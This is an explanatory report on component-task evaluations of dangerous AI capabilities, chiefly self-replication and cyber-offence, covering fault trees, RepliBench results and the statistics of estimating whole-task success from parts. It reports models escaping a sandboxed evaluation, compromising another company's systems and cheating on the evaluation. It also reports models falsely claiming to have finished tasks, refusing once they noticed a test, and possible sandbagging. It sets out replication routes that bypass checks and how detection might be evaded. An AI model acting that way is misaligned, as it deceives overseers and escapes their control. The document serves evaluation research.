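# Component-Task Evaluations as Early Evidence of Dangerous AI Capabilities

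## What is a component-task evaluation, and why test the parts?

A component-task evaluation tests whether an AI system can carry out one step, or exercise one skill, that a larger dangerous activity requires. Evaluators use these tests when they cannot, or would rather not, let a system attempt the whole activity, such as breaking into a company's network or keeping copies of itself running on rented computers without human help. They hope the tests will give early warning of the full capability. A model that fails at the steps is probably not close to the full activity, but it deserves a closer look once it begins to manage them.

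These tests are one kind of dangerous-capability evaluation. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers assess how capable a model is of causing extreme harm, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that an impressive skill counts as dangerous only if it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm.

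One component task for self-replication, for example, is to set up a rented server, install a freely available language model on it and confirm that the model produces text. This is ordinary systems administration. The end-to-end capability, meaning the ability to carry out the whole activity without human help, is far more demanding. The AI system would have to install its own model, pay for the server with money it had obtained itself, keep the copy running, and change its approach when something failed.

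### What goes into a score

A language model only produces text, so to act it needs an agent scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work over many steps. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of permitted actions. The model writes out an action, the scaffold executes it on a computer and adds the result to the text the model sees, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or gets stuck. Any score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together, and the scaffold can affect it a great deal. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared the strongest models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents built by outside developers. On a public set of software-engineering problems in late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap had narrowed by the institute's most recent tests, though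 the institute could not say why.

Scaffolding is one kind of elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model can give. Evaluators can also use better prompts, more computing time, or fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrower set of examples. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that differences in elicitation affected results on certain agent tasks much more than differences between model versions. A low score after little elicitation therefore reflects the evaluators' limited effort as well as the model's ability.

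Scores also depend on how many attempts the evaluators allow. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a pass@10 of about 65%, and a pass@10 of 50% requires a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. Pass@10 is the right measure when someone can retry freely and can tell when an attempt has worked, but it is too generous for an intrusion in which the first mistake sets off an alarm.

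Evaluators then compare scores with a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires a stated response once a model reaches it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers), describes these thresholds as central to companies' safety frameworks. The developer names a capability in advance and tests whether a new model has it.

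Component tasks nearly always measure a model's capability rather than its propensity, which is its tendency to apply its abilities harmfully. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished the two and wanted separate tests for each. A model may be able to copy itself but never try, or it may try and fail. Evaluators work to keep propensity from affecting the result. In METR's first published agent tests, human overseers edited the model's refusals so that it would continue. In one run they did so ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions.

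### From twelve tasks to government test suites

Those tests date from 2023, when METR was still the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues wanted to know how close models were then to "autonomous replication and adaptation". They defined this as an agent's ability to make money, spend it on computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and adapt when a strategy fails. They built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each the same 12 tasks.

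The suite mixed small tasks with nearly whole ones. In the easiest tasks, an agent had to find a password in a file system or look up a figure on Wikipedia. A harder task was to set up an open model on a rented server. One of the hardest was a complete phishing exercise against a student who had agreed to take part, with the overseers intercepting the messages and playing the student's side. A human marked each of the 48 runs as complete, partially complete or not complete.

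The agents solved only the easiest tasks. On the harder ones, they often proposed sensible plans and carried out many of the individual steps, but failed to get past the difficulties that came up along the way. In the phishing exercise, one agent took more than a hundred actions but had researched a different person with the same name as its target. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from replicating on their own, but warned that the tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models. One of their comparisons supports this warning, because the released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an earlier version, even though OpenAI had fine-tuned it for helpfulness and harmlessness, not replication.

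These results, like all others from before 2025, are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was describing frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos as increasingly capable of executing cyberattacks autonomously. The 2023 tests remain useful for their design and for how carefully their makers limited their conclusions.

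Large suites of component tasks came with government testing. The UK's AI Security Institute began evaluating frontier models in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 by the time it published its trends report. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents that report as the product of two years of government-led work. The institute has hundreds of questions and tasks, many of them graded automatically, whereas METR had a dozen tasks marked by hand. The institute normally runs each task ten times per model. Its tasks include capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text, and *RepliBench*, its set of 20 task families on self-replication. The institute also runs longer tests on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which it can safely test an intrusion of many steps.

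### Why evaluators test the parts

The most obvious reasons to test the parts are safety and the law. If a model passes a fully realistic test of self-replication, it has actually replicated itself. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a poorly managed test of this kind could lead to actual proliferation, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that testing the full extent of weapons and cyber risks raises legal as well as safety problems. With a component task, evaluators can supply an account, simulate a payment service or stop at a harmless point.

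The danger has since become real. On July 21, 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, gained internet access and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The incident is a good argument against connecting a capable model to anything valuable for the sake of realism. It is a weaker argument for component tasks, because a narrow task protects nobody if the model can escape the computer it runs on.

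Testing a whole scenario also takes more resources than testing its parts. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes "bottleneck" assessments, which test particular skills that experts think stand between an actor and severe harm, from "threat simulations", which run through large parts of a scenario. Bottleneck assessments take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Threat simulations are "extremely resource intensive", and the forum doubts that developers can run them on every model. When a company releases several models a year, bottleneck assessments are probably the only kind it can run on all of them.

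An end-to-end test also shows little before a model succeeds. If an activity has ten steps and is scored only on completion, a model that has mastered nine of them gets the same zero as a model that has mastered none, so the test gives no warning while a warning would still be useful. A failure does not reveal its cause either. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) points out that in long security tasks, the final result does not show whether the agent ever reached the step of interest.

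Partial scores, by contrast, can show a trend. Shevlane and colleagues asked for tests with a wide range of difficulty so that researchers could follow a capability as it approached a threshold. On 11 of the 20 families of replication tasks used by the AI Security Institute, for example, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute still thought those two models unlikely to replicate under real conditions, so models at both dates would probably have scored zero on an end-to-end test.

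The institute cautions that its tasks are simplified versions of the real actions and that success on them does not guarantee success in the real world. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues also knew of no evidence that scores of this sort rise smoothly as models grow. If scores can jump, a gradual rise in the curve so far is little help in predicting the next model's score.

### What a failure rules out and what a success rules in

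An agent that could replicate on its own could surely set up a server. Kinniment and colleagues built their suite on this reasoning and deliberately chose tasks easier than replication. They were fairly confident that an agent capable of replicating in messy, real conditions would solve most or all of the twelve tasks, so an agent that solved only the easy ones very probably lacked that capability. Results showing that a model very probably lacks a capability are rule-out evidence.

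Success on component tasks does not show that a model can replicate itself, since many agents can set up a server but cannot replicate. The AI Security Institute takes failure on the parts as a sign that a model likely cannot replicate, but does not claim that success on every part guarantees that it can.

Even the sound inference, from failing a component task to lacking the dangerous capability, rests on assumptions. The dangerous activity must require the task, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, in which case a model could fail the test and still contribute to harm in ways nobody examined. The model must also fail because it lacks the ability, not because of a poor scaffold, a refusal, or sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out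 that many safety arguments also assume evaluators will see precursor capabilities, which appear before a dangerous capability and so give warning of it.

Statistics also make it harder to rule out a capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, observe that current practice readily shows that a model can do something but rarely gives rigorous evidence that it cannot. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is below about 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

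When a test finds no dangerous capability, the strength of that evidence depends on how often a capable model would succeed at the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to harmful behaviour. If the behaviour is rare, finding none is almost no evidence of safety, while a single reproduced finding is strong evidence of danger. If the behaviour is common enough that a test should find it, finding none is evidence of safety. For the same reason, easy component tasks are better suited to ruling out a capability such as replication. A model that could replicate should pass them nearly every time, so repeated failures are evidence that it can't.

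Official assessments are now cautious about ruling out dangerous capabilities. The *Singapore Consensus* states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models could provide such help. There is a wide middle ground between ruling a capability out and showing that a model has it, and a model that passes the component tasks may well fall there.

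Rule-in evidence is a result showing that a model very probably has a capability. A passed component task is rule-in evidence for that component, but the most direct rule-in evidence for the whole capability is a complete run under realistic conditions. Component scores can mislead evaluators about the whole in either direction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that strong performance on a reasoning task does not establish reliable planning or execution, and that several moderate abilities may support effective action when someone combines them in a suitable workflow. An evaluator who relies on the strong reasoning score therefore risks a false alarm, which is a signal of a dangerous capability the model lacks. An evaluator who sees only moderate scores risks a miss, which is a dangerous capability the test failed to signal.

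### The decision at stake

Shevlane and colleagues argued that sufficiently worrying test results should lead a developer to delay a planned training run or pause one under way, and that a risky run might eventually need approval from an outside auditor or regulator. A halt finding would go further. It is an official determination, under an international agreement, that the condition for stopping frontier training now holds. It would presumably bind many developers besides the one whose model triggered it, so a false alarm would make them all stop training unnecessarily. A miss could be worse, since training would continue past the point where it should have stopped under the agreement. Company thresholds and treaty proposals differ in what evidence would count.

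Component-task evaluations raise the questions of how well success on the parts predicts success on the whole, and whether success on the parts should be enough for a halt finding. Answering the first does not settle the second. Success on the parts might justify a halt even if it is a mediocre predictor, because waiting for proof of the whole could mean waiting too long, but if a halt would be disruptive and hard to undo, even good predictive power might not be enough.

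## How is a dangerous capability broken into parts?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) broke self-replication into parts to build RepliBench, which it announced in April 2025. To identify the parts, AISI adapted fault tree analysis, a method safety engineers have used since the 1960s to work out how a system could fail.

### How a fault tree works

The analyst starts with the outcome to be prevented, called the top event, and asks what would have to happen to cause it. A gate joins these causes to the top event. An AND gate means the event happens only if every branch below it happens, while an OR gate means any one branch is enough. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way until the events are simple enough to test or measure directly. These final events are called the leaves of the tree.

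Suppose the top event is a blackout in a hospital's operating theatre. It happens if the mains supply fails and the backup generator fails too, so an AND gate joins the two. The generator fails if it has no fuel or if its starter is broken, so an OR gate joins those. Writing ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

blackout = mains failure ∧ (no fuel ∨ broken starter)

A blackout occurs if the mains fails while the tank is empty or the starter is broken. Engineers call each of these two combinations of leaf events a minimal cut set, because it is just enough to cause the top event. To rule out a blackout, the hospital has to prevent at least one event in every cut set. A perfectly reliable mains supply would do this for both sets. Repairing the starter deals with only one set, so the theatre can still go dark if the mains fails while the tank is empty.

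When evaluators draw such a tree for an AI capability, the top event is the model carrying out the dangerous activity, and each leaf is a task the model might manage, which can be turned into a test. Failing one branch blocks an AND gate, but an OR gate is blocked only if the model fails every branch. The top event is ruled out only if the model fails at least one task in every cut set. A single failed test is enough only if every route to the top event requires that task.

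### The four branches of RepliBench

AISI concluded that a model would need four capabilities to replicate in the wild. An AND gate joins them because the model would need all four. "Compute" means computing power, usually on rented servers, and "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Domain | What the model must be able to do | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Extract its own weights from a controlled environment | Move a set of weights to another server, past security measures of varying strength |
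| Replicating onto compute | Set itself up on new machines | Put working copies of itself on a network of machines, where each copy must be able to do the same |
| Obtaining resources | Acquire the money or compute to run new copies | Open an account with a cloud provider, including simulated email and text-message checks |
| Persistence | Keep its access to the machines and avoid returning to human control for long periods | Build a system for controlling a network of machines, following a fixed specification |

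The institute divided each domain further until it reached skills it could test, which gave it 20 task families. A family is a group of tasks on one skill, often at several levels of difficulty. In the family on moving weights, for example, the harder variants have stronger defences. The announcement gives the total number of tasks as 65 in the text and 86 in the caption to its diagram of the tree. The institute ran every task in an isolated environment and, where it could, simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

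The leaves differ a lot in size. One of the smallest tasks is to create a bitcoin wallet and send a payment from it. Putting working copies on a network is much closer to a whole activity. In this task, which the institute calls "recursive replication", an agent has to install a model and the program that runs it on several machines, and the copy then has to do the same. A fault tree has no natural stopping point, so the evaluators choose one. If they make the leaves larger, each test includes more of the work of joining steps together.

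### What the models could do

AISI tested seven frontier models on the suite for its April 2025 results. The best model had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of 9 families. These figures are generous because pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. No model could do everything the tree required.

The models did best where they had a well-defined interface. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, choose servers of the right size and handle cryptocurrency payments. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a simulated "Know Your Customer" check, the identity check that banks and payment companies run on new customers. They also struggled to set up copies that kept running reliably, and to get model weights past more realistic defences.

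The institute's December 2025 trends report found that the best score on 11 families rose from under 5% to over 60%. That score is an average success rate, a stricter measure than the one behind the April 2025 result of 15 families out of 20, so the 60% does not show a decline from April.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that, in the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models were better at the early stages of replication (getting compute and money) than at the later ones (copying themselves onto the compute and keeping access to it). The April results showed much the same pattern. The third-quarter scores appear to be the latest the institute has published, but they are more than a year old and therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026. More recent evidence on replication comes from other tests.

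Neither headline figure accounts for how the tasks combine in the tree. Suppose a model passes 15 families and fails five. If one of the five is a necessary step on every route to replication, that failure rules replication out. If all five are alternatives to things the model can already do, replication is still possible. The score is 15 out of 20 in both cases. An average is useful for following progress, but judging whether a model can replicate requires looking at which tasks it failed and where they are in the tree.

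The strength of a failure as evidence of inability also depends on how difficult the variant was. If a model fails to move weights past the strongest defences in the suite, that is weak evidence, because a real developer's defences may be weaker. Failing with hardly any defences in place would be much stronger evidence.

### When does a failed part rule out the whole?

"Under the model we are considering", the institute writes, "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". It offers this inference as support for "inability-based safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. The opening condition matters because the inference depends on the tree being right.

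A smaller tree makes the problem easier to see. Suppose an evaluator decides that a model can replicate only if it obtains its weights (W), passes an identity check (K), buys server time (B), runs a copy on the server (C) and keeps its access (A). Then

replication = W ∧ K ∧ B ∧ C ∧ A

The model under test passes everything except the identity check, K. The only cut set includes K, so the evaluator concludes, correctly given the tree, that the model cannot replicate.

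Now suppose that a person rents the server and gives the model the password. The person might be an accomplice, or might have no idea what the server is for. Call this H. It takes the place of both the identity check and the purchase:

replication = W ∧ ((K ∧ B) ∨ H) ∧ C ∧ A

The model and its scores are the same, but there is now a second cut set (W, H, C and A) that does not include the identity check, so the failed test no longer rules anything out.

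AISI allowed for this when it described the real result. It wrote that models that failed the identity check would face significant barriers to traditional finance "without human enablers", a much narrower claim than saying they could not obtain resources. The same models could already handle cryptocurrency and sometimes talk simulated people out of their money, so some ways of obtaining resources probably never required the identity check.

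The end-to-end capability excludes human help by definition, so a model that needs a person to rent its server lacks it. But a copy running outside its developer's control is about as dangerous whether a person or the model rented the server. An evaluator who rules out only the unaided capability has therefore answered a narrower question than most people would want answered.

### Routes that the designers left out

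Evaluators can easily think of human help as a route, but other routes are harder to foresee, and some do not exist when the evaluators draw the tree. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published by Anthropic in October, examined whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman think models may be months away from doing so. Such a replicator might take days to double in number, but it would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off.

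If that route works, a model needs no cloud account, payment or identity check, so it could fail every test of renting and paying for servers and still have somewhere to run.

Whether a model's weights are public affects what the tests of obtaining weights can show. Zhou and Freeman note that a replicating model could carry its weights along or download them again from a public site. If the developer has published the weights, the model doesn't need to steal them, so failing the weight-moving task wouldn't prevent it from replicating. For a closed model, the same failure is still evidence that it can't replicate. However, an agent might copy only its scaffold and keep sending requests to the original model over the internet. This would be a weaker form of replication because the developer could cut off access, but it wouldn't require the weights. The right task tree therefore depends on the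 model under test and on what the evaluators count as a copy.

Careful review by experts does not guarantee a complete list either. In a parallel case from network security, AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), put the design through a security review and planted no way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they used attack paths the designers had not intentionally placed.

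The models had some advantages. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If anything, the setup error supports the point about incomplete lists, because the designers had not meant to leave that in either. A fault tree for replication covers far more than one company's network, so the people who write it are less likely to list everything.

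Because the task tree may be incomplete, there is a limit to what an evaluator can conclude from a failed test. An evaluator who concludes that a model cannot replicate because it failed a necessary task can be wrong in two ways. The model might be able to do the task, or it might have a workable route around the task that is missing from the tree. The chance of being wrong is at most the sum of these two probabilities. If, for illustration, they are 1% and 10%, the chance of being wrong could be as high as 11%, and repeating the test, however many times, could lower that limit only to 10%. Beyond a certain point, the evaluator would do better to look for missing routes than to repeat the test.

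Repetition may not remove the first kind of error either. While running RepliBench, AISI saw models report that they had finished a task when they had taken no action, and stop early despite instructions to continue. Some noticed that they were in a simulation and then refused to go on. Others skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. A model that refuses because it has noticed the simulation may do so every time, so it would consistently score zero, and that score would be weak evidence about its ability.

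### Looking for steps that no route avoids

If the breakdown leaves out some routes to a capability, evaluators can narrow their claim. For example, a good set of tests could support the claim that a model cannot rent servers in its own name and copy itself onto them without human help. However, this narrower claim doesn't cover the other ways a model might spread.

They can also base the argument on steps that every route requires. The identity check is a poor choice because there are many ways around it. AISI also expected scores on it to improve substantially with the next models, since image generation had advanced after the tests ended. Running a copy on a new machine is a far better choice, because a model that cannot do this has not replicated its weights by any route. Keeping access to each machine falls in between, since a model that spreads quickly might not need any particular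 machine for long.

By this standard, the 2025 results contained reasonable evidence against replication, mainly the weak scores on copying and, to a lesser extent, on persistence. The failed identity checks added little. That evidence was soon out of date. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Getting a model to run is only part of copying oneself, but every route requires it, and even small models can now usually do it. Ruling out replication would now require a failure on another leaf of the tree, and the other leaves are easier to avoid.

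### What is missing when every part passes

AISI rejects the opposite inference, that a model has the whole capability if it passes every part, partly because its tasks are simplified. It also notes that tests in controlled settings leave out practical obstacles such as delays, costs and the difficulty of making separate systems work together. But even perfectly realistic tasks would not justify the inference, because a model that can carry out each step may still be unable to carry out the whole activity.

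In a component test, the evaluators choose the step and tell the agent to do it, such as opening an account or building a control system to a given specification. An agent replicating on its own would have to decide that it needed an account, choose a provider it could afford, and recognise when a plan was no longer worth pursuing. An agent could excel at all 20 task families and still be unable to decide which task to do next.

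The evaluators also supply whatever the step requires. If the task is to install a model on a server, they provide a server and a working password. In the full activity, the agent has to use a server it rented earlier, which may be too small for the model. It also has to keep track of its accounts, passwords and remaining money, and keep each result in a form the next step can use.

Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found a similar problem in biology. Models could retrieve the pieces of a DNA design from online databases but often failed to join them in the right order.

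Errors carry over too. When an agent fails a component test, the attempt ends and the next one starts from a clean copy of the environment. Outside the test, a suspended account stays suspended and money spent on the wrong server is gone. The agent has to notice the error, which may have happened several steps earlier, and recover from it. The GPT-4 and Claude agents of 2023 were poor at this. Even without lasting damage, small failure rates at each step can add up over a long sequence.

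Staying undetected is the hardest of these to test in pieces. AISI says that a model replicating in the real world would have to complete several actions in sequence while remaining undetected. RepliBench covers some of this in its persistence domain, but detection often depends on the pattern of several actions. Neither a new cloud account nor a large download is unusual on its own, but a provider's fraud team might well notice a new account that pays in cryptocurrency, downloads a very large file within minutes and then starts opening further accounts. A test that simulates the provider without a fraud team cannot show whether the agent would avoid detection.

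All of this can go into the tree as one more branch under the top AND gate. Call it J, for joining the steps. In the small example:

replication = W ∧ ((K ∧ B) ∨ H) ∧ C ∧ A ∧ J

A model can pass the tests for every other leaf and still fail to replicate because it lacks J, which tests of separate steps barely measure. Evaluators risk a false alarm if they leave out J and treat a full set of passes as proof of the capability, and they risk missing a real one if they leave out an alternative such as H and treat one failure as proof of inability. Better tests of the existing leaves would correct neither mistake. Evaluators can look for missing alternatives by asking more people, including attackers, how they would get around a failed step. To measure J, they need to have a model carry out several steps in a row.

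## How far can the success of a whole task be calculated from its parts?

Having a model carry out many steps in a row is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so evaluators often try to calculate the success rate of the whole task from separate scores on its parts. The simplest way is to multiply the scores together.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an activity has two steps and an agent succeeds at each of them nine times out of ten. Of 100 attempts, about 90 get past the first step. If the second step is as likely to succeed in those 90 as in any other attempt, about 81 finish. For n steps with success rates p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the product rule is

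P(whole) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The probability of completing an activity is the product of the success rates of its steps, or pⁿ if all n steps have the same rate p. This rule holds only if every step is necessary and the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one step does not change the odds at another.

A small failure rate at each step becomes a large failure rate for the whole task over a long chain of steps. The table shows this for 32 steps, the length of one simulated network intrusion that evaluators use.

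| Success rate per step | Success rate for 32 steps in a row |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

An agent whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 95% scores only slightly better on component tests, but it completes the chain more than five times as often. At 98% per step, it completes the chain more than half the time. Component scores can therefore level off near their maximum just as the agent starts to complete the whole task.

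Evaluators may not see the difference on a given task. The AI Security Institute usually runs each task ten times. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten runs, and one that succeeds 98% of the time has about an 82% chance. Either agent could therefore get a perfect score, although the second would complete the chain about fifteen times as often as the first.

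To calculate the chance of completing a whole task with one try at each part, pass@10 scores must first be converted to single-try success rates. A pass@10 of 50% is only about 6.7% per independent try. With one try at each of four such parts in a row, an agent would complete all four about 2 times in 100,000. With ten tries at each part, it would succeed 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the time, roughly 3,000 times as often. A pass@10 above 50%, which the best model reached on most of the RepliBench task families, is therefore consistent with very different chances of completing the whole task.

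The 6.7% is also a minimum. If the model always solves half the tasks in a family and never solves the other half, its pass@10 is again 50%, but so is its success rate on a single try. Evaluators can remove this ambiguity by publishing the single-try rate as well.

### Steps that depend on each other

Without independence, the success rates of the parts only set limits on the success rate of the whole. The whole cannot succeed more often than its weakest part, because every successful run includes a success at that part. The lower limit comes from counting failures. If each of three parts fails in 10% of runs, at most 30% of runs contain a failure, so at least 70% succeed. In general,

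max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(whole) ≤ the smallest p

If a task has three parts and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task's success rate can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The product rule gives 73%. For 32 steps at 90% each, the range is 0% to 90%, which provides almost no information. At 98% each, it is 36% to 98%.

When steps share a cause of failure, the success rate for the whole task moves towards the upper limit. For example, a model might refuse to do anything in one run out of ten, because it recognises the task as harmful, and otherwise never fail. It would score 90% on every part and also complete 90% of 32-step runs, where the product rule predicts 3%. Competition between steps for a fixed allowance of time or computing power has the opposite effect, because an agent that uses most of the allowance on one step has little left for the next.

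Some published figures for whole tasks appear to come from multiplying the scores for the parts. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose tools with no more power than a request needs. Models had to pick the right skill from a library and, in a separate set of requests, the right tools for a skill they had been given. The paper reports "end-to-end" success of 6.4% to 14.3%. The top figure equals the best model's two scores multiplied together (54.8% × 26.1%), and the bottom figure matches the product of another model's scores. Even if the two scores had come from the same requests, the best model's success rate on both steps together could be anywhere from 0% to 26%. Readers who see an end-to-end figure should check whether anyone ran the whole task.

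The limits also require each p to be the success rate at that step during the full activity. Component tests rarely meet this condition because they measure the rate from a clean start. If an agent does worse at a step when continuing from its own half-finished work, the whole task can succeed less often than the lower limit calculated from component scores.

### Retries, saved progress and other routes

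A real agent can often try again. How much this helps depends on what a failure costs, as Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. They consider a task of k steps, each with success rate p, and an agent that can make B attempts at single steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the chance of finishing is about

B × pᵏ

as long as this number is small. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the chance is about

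(B × p)ᵏ / k!

as long as B × p is small (k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1). Checkpoints that save some of the progress give results in between.

Whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure can greatly change its chance of finishing. With a 6.7% success rate on each of the four parts and 100 attempts, an agent finishes about 0.2% of the time if each failure wipes out all its progress. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes among the 100 attempts, and it finishes about 91% of the time.

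Both calculations assume that each try is independent, but agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks, so retries help less than predicted. *FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for generating tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. It reports that an agent using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 27% of these tasks in one try and 35% within three, while independent tries would have brought it to 61%. On a different set of tasks, the same agent went from 57% to 82%, against a predicted 92%.

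Evaluators also limit how long an agent can work in a single run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the usual caps on computing power changes the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. A step that fails under a tight cap may succeed under a looser one, and calculating the whole chain's success from its steps compounds the difference.

Alternative routes raise the figure too. If an agent can do a step in either of two ways, with independent success rates q₁ and q₂, and can try both, its chance at that step is

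1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

If a task has four steps and each independently has a 50% chance of success, the whole task succeeds about 6% of the time. If every step also has a second, independent route with a 50% chance of success, the figure rises to about 32%. An evaluator who tests only one route per step and multiplies the success rates will therefore underestimate the chance of completing the task, even if the measurements are perfect.

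### Estimating rare successes from milestones

Calculating from parts is most attractive when successes are so rare that evaluators are unlikely to see one by running the whole task. If an agent completes a task once in 10,000 tries, evaluators would need about 10,000 runs to expect a single success. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed two ways around this problem. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) then compared estimates from both methods with measured success rates.

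In the milestone method, evaluators divide the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order. They start the agent at each one with all the earlier work already done, count how often it reaches the next, and multiply:

P(whole) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁)

Each factor in this version of the product rule is the success rate among runs that have reached that step, so the steps don't have to be independent. However, the prepared starting points must resemble the ones the agent would reach by itself, and no successful route may skip or reorder a milestone. Phuong and colleagues prepared the starting points from a human-written solution. An agent may find it easier to continue a careful person's work than its own, which would make the estimate too high.

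The method gives evaluators much more information from the same number of runs. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent reaches each 10% of the time, so it completes the task 1% of the time. In 100 runs of the whole task, evaluators have a 37% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 runs at each milestone, they can expect about ten successes at each.

Multiplying the results for each milestone can give a much lower upper limit on a model's chance of success than the same number of attempts at the whole task. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of success in one complete run was very probably below 1 in 2,700. Forty failures at the whole task would have supported an upper limit of about 9%.

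That figure applies to a single run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same forty failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, it could make 185 attempts if each failure sends it back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both numbers assume that the task has no other route and that the prepared starting points were representative.

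Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten small tasks, such as debugging a script or following a trail of puzzles through a set of folders. Each task had two to eight milestones. They ran GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 on each task 100 times from start to finish, and 100 times at each milestone. They started the later milestones from the agent's own earlier successes instead of a human solution.

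At first, a run counted as successful only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. The method worked well by this standard. Over the ten tasks, the estimates averaged 44% and the measured success rates averaged 46%, and only one measured rate fell outside its 97.5% interval.

They then counted any run that ended with the right final answer, which is what matters in practice. The average measured rate rose to 58%, but the estimates did not change. They were too low on all ten tasks, by an average of 14 percentage points, and seven of the measured rates fell outside their intervals. Since the multiplication had worked under the stricter standard, most of the error must have come from runs that reached the right answer without passing every milestone as planned. The gap was about 40 points on the puzzle trail (39% estimated, 79% measured) but less than one point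 on a task of repeatedly doubling a number, where there is hardly any other way to reach the answer.

The largest relative error was on the hardest task, where the estimate was 0.1% and the measured rate was 3%. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only three successes in 100 runs. Still, a dangerous capability that is just emerging would resemble this task more than the easier ones, and a thirtyfold underestimate could lead evaluators to conclude that the capability is absent when they should be concerned.

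Phuong and colleagues had a second method, called expert best-of-N, for milestones that the agent could not pass. At every turn, evaluators collect N possible next actions from the model and rank them from most to least probable. A human expert then picks the first one that would make progress. If it is number i on the list, the turn contributes a factor of

1 / (i × (i + 1))

The factor is 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The estimate for the whole task is the product of these factors.

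Even an easy turn, at which nearly any action would work, cuts the estimate at least in half, so ten easy turns reduce it to less than 1 in 1,000. In the number-doubling task, which has eight milestones, the agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the method gave an estimate of 0.4%, which is 1/2 to the eighth power. The highest estimate for any of the ten tasks was 14%, on a task that the agent solved 76% of the time.

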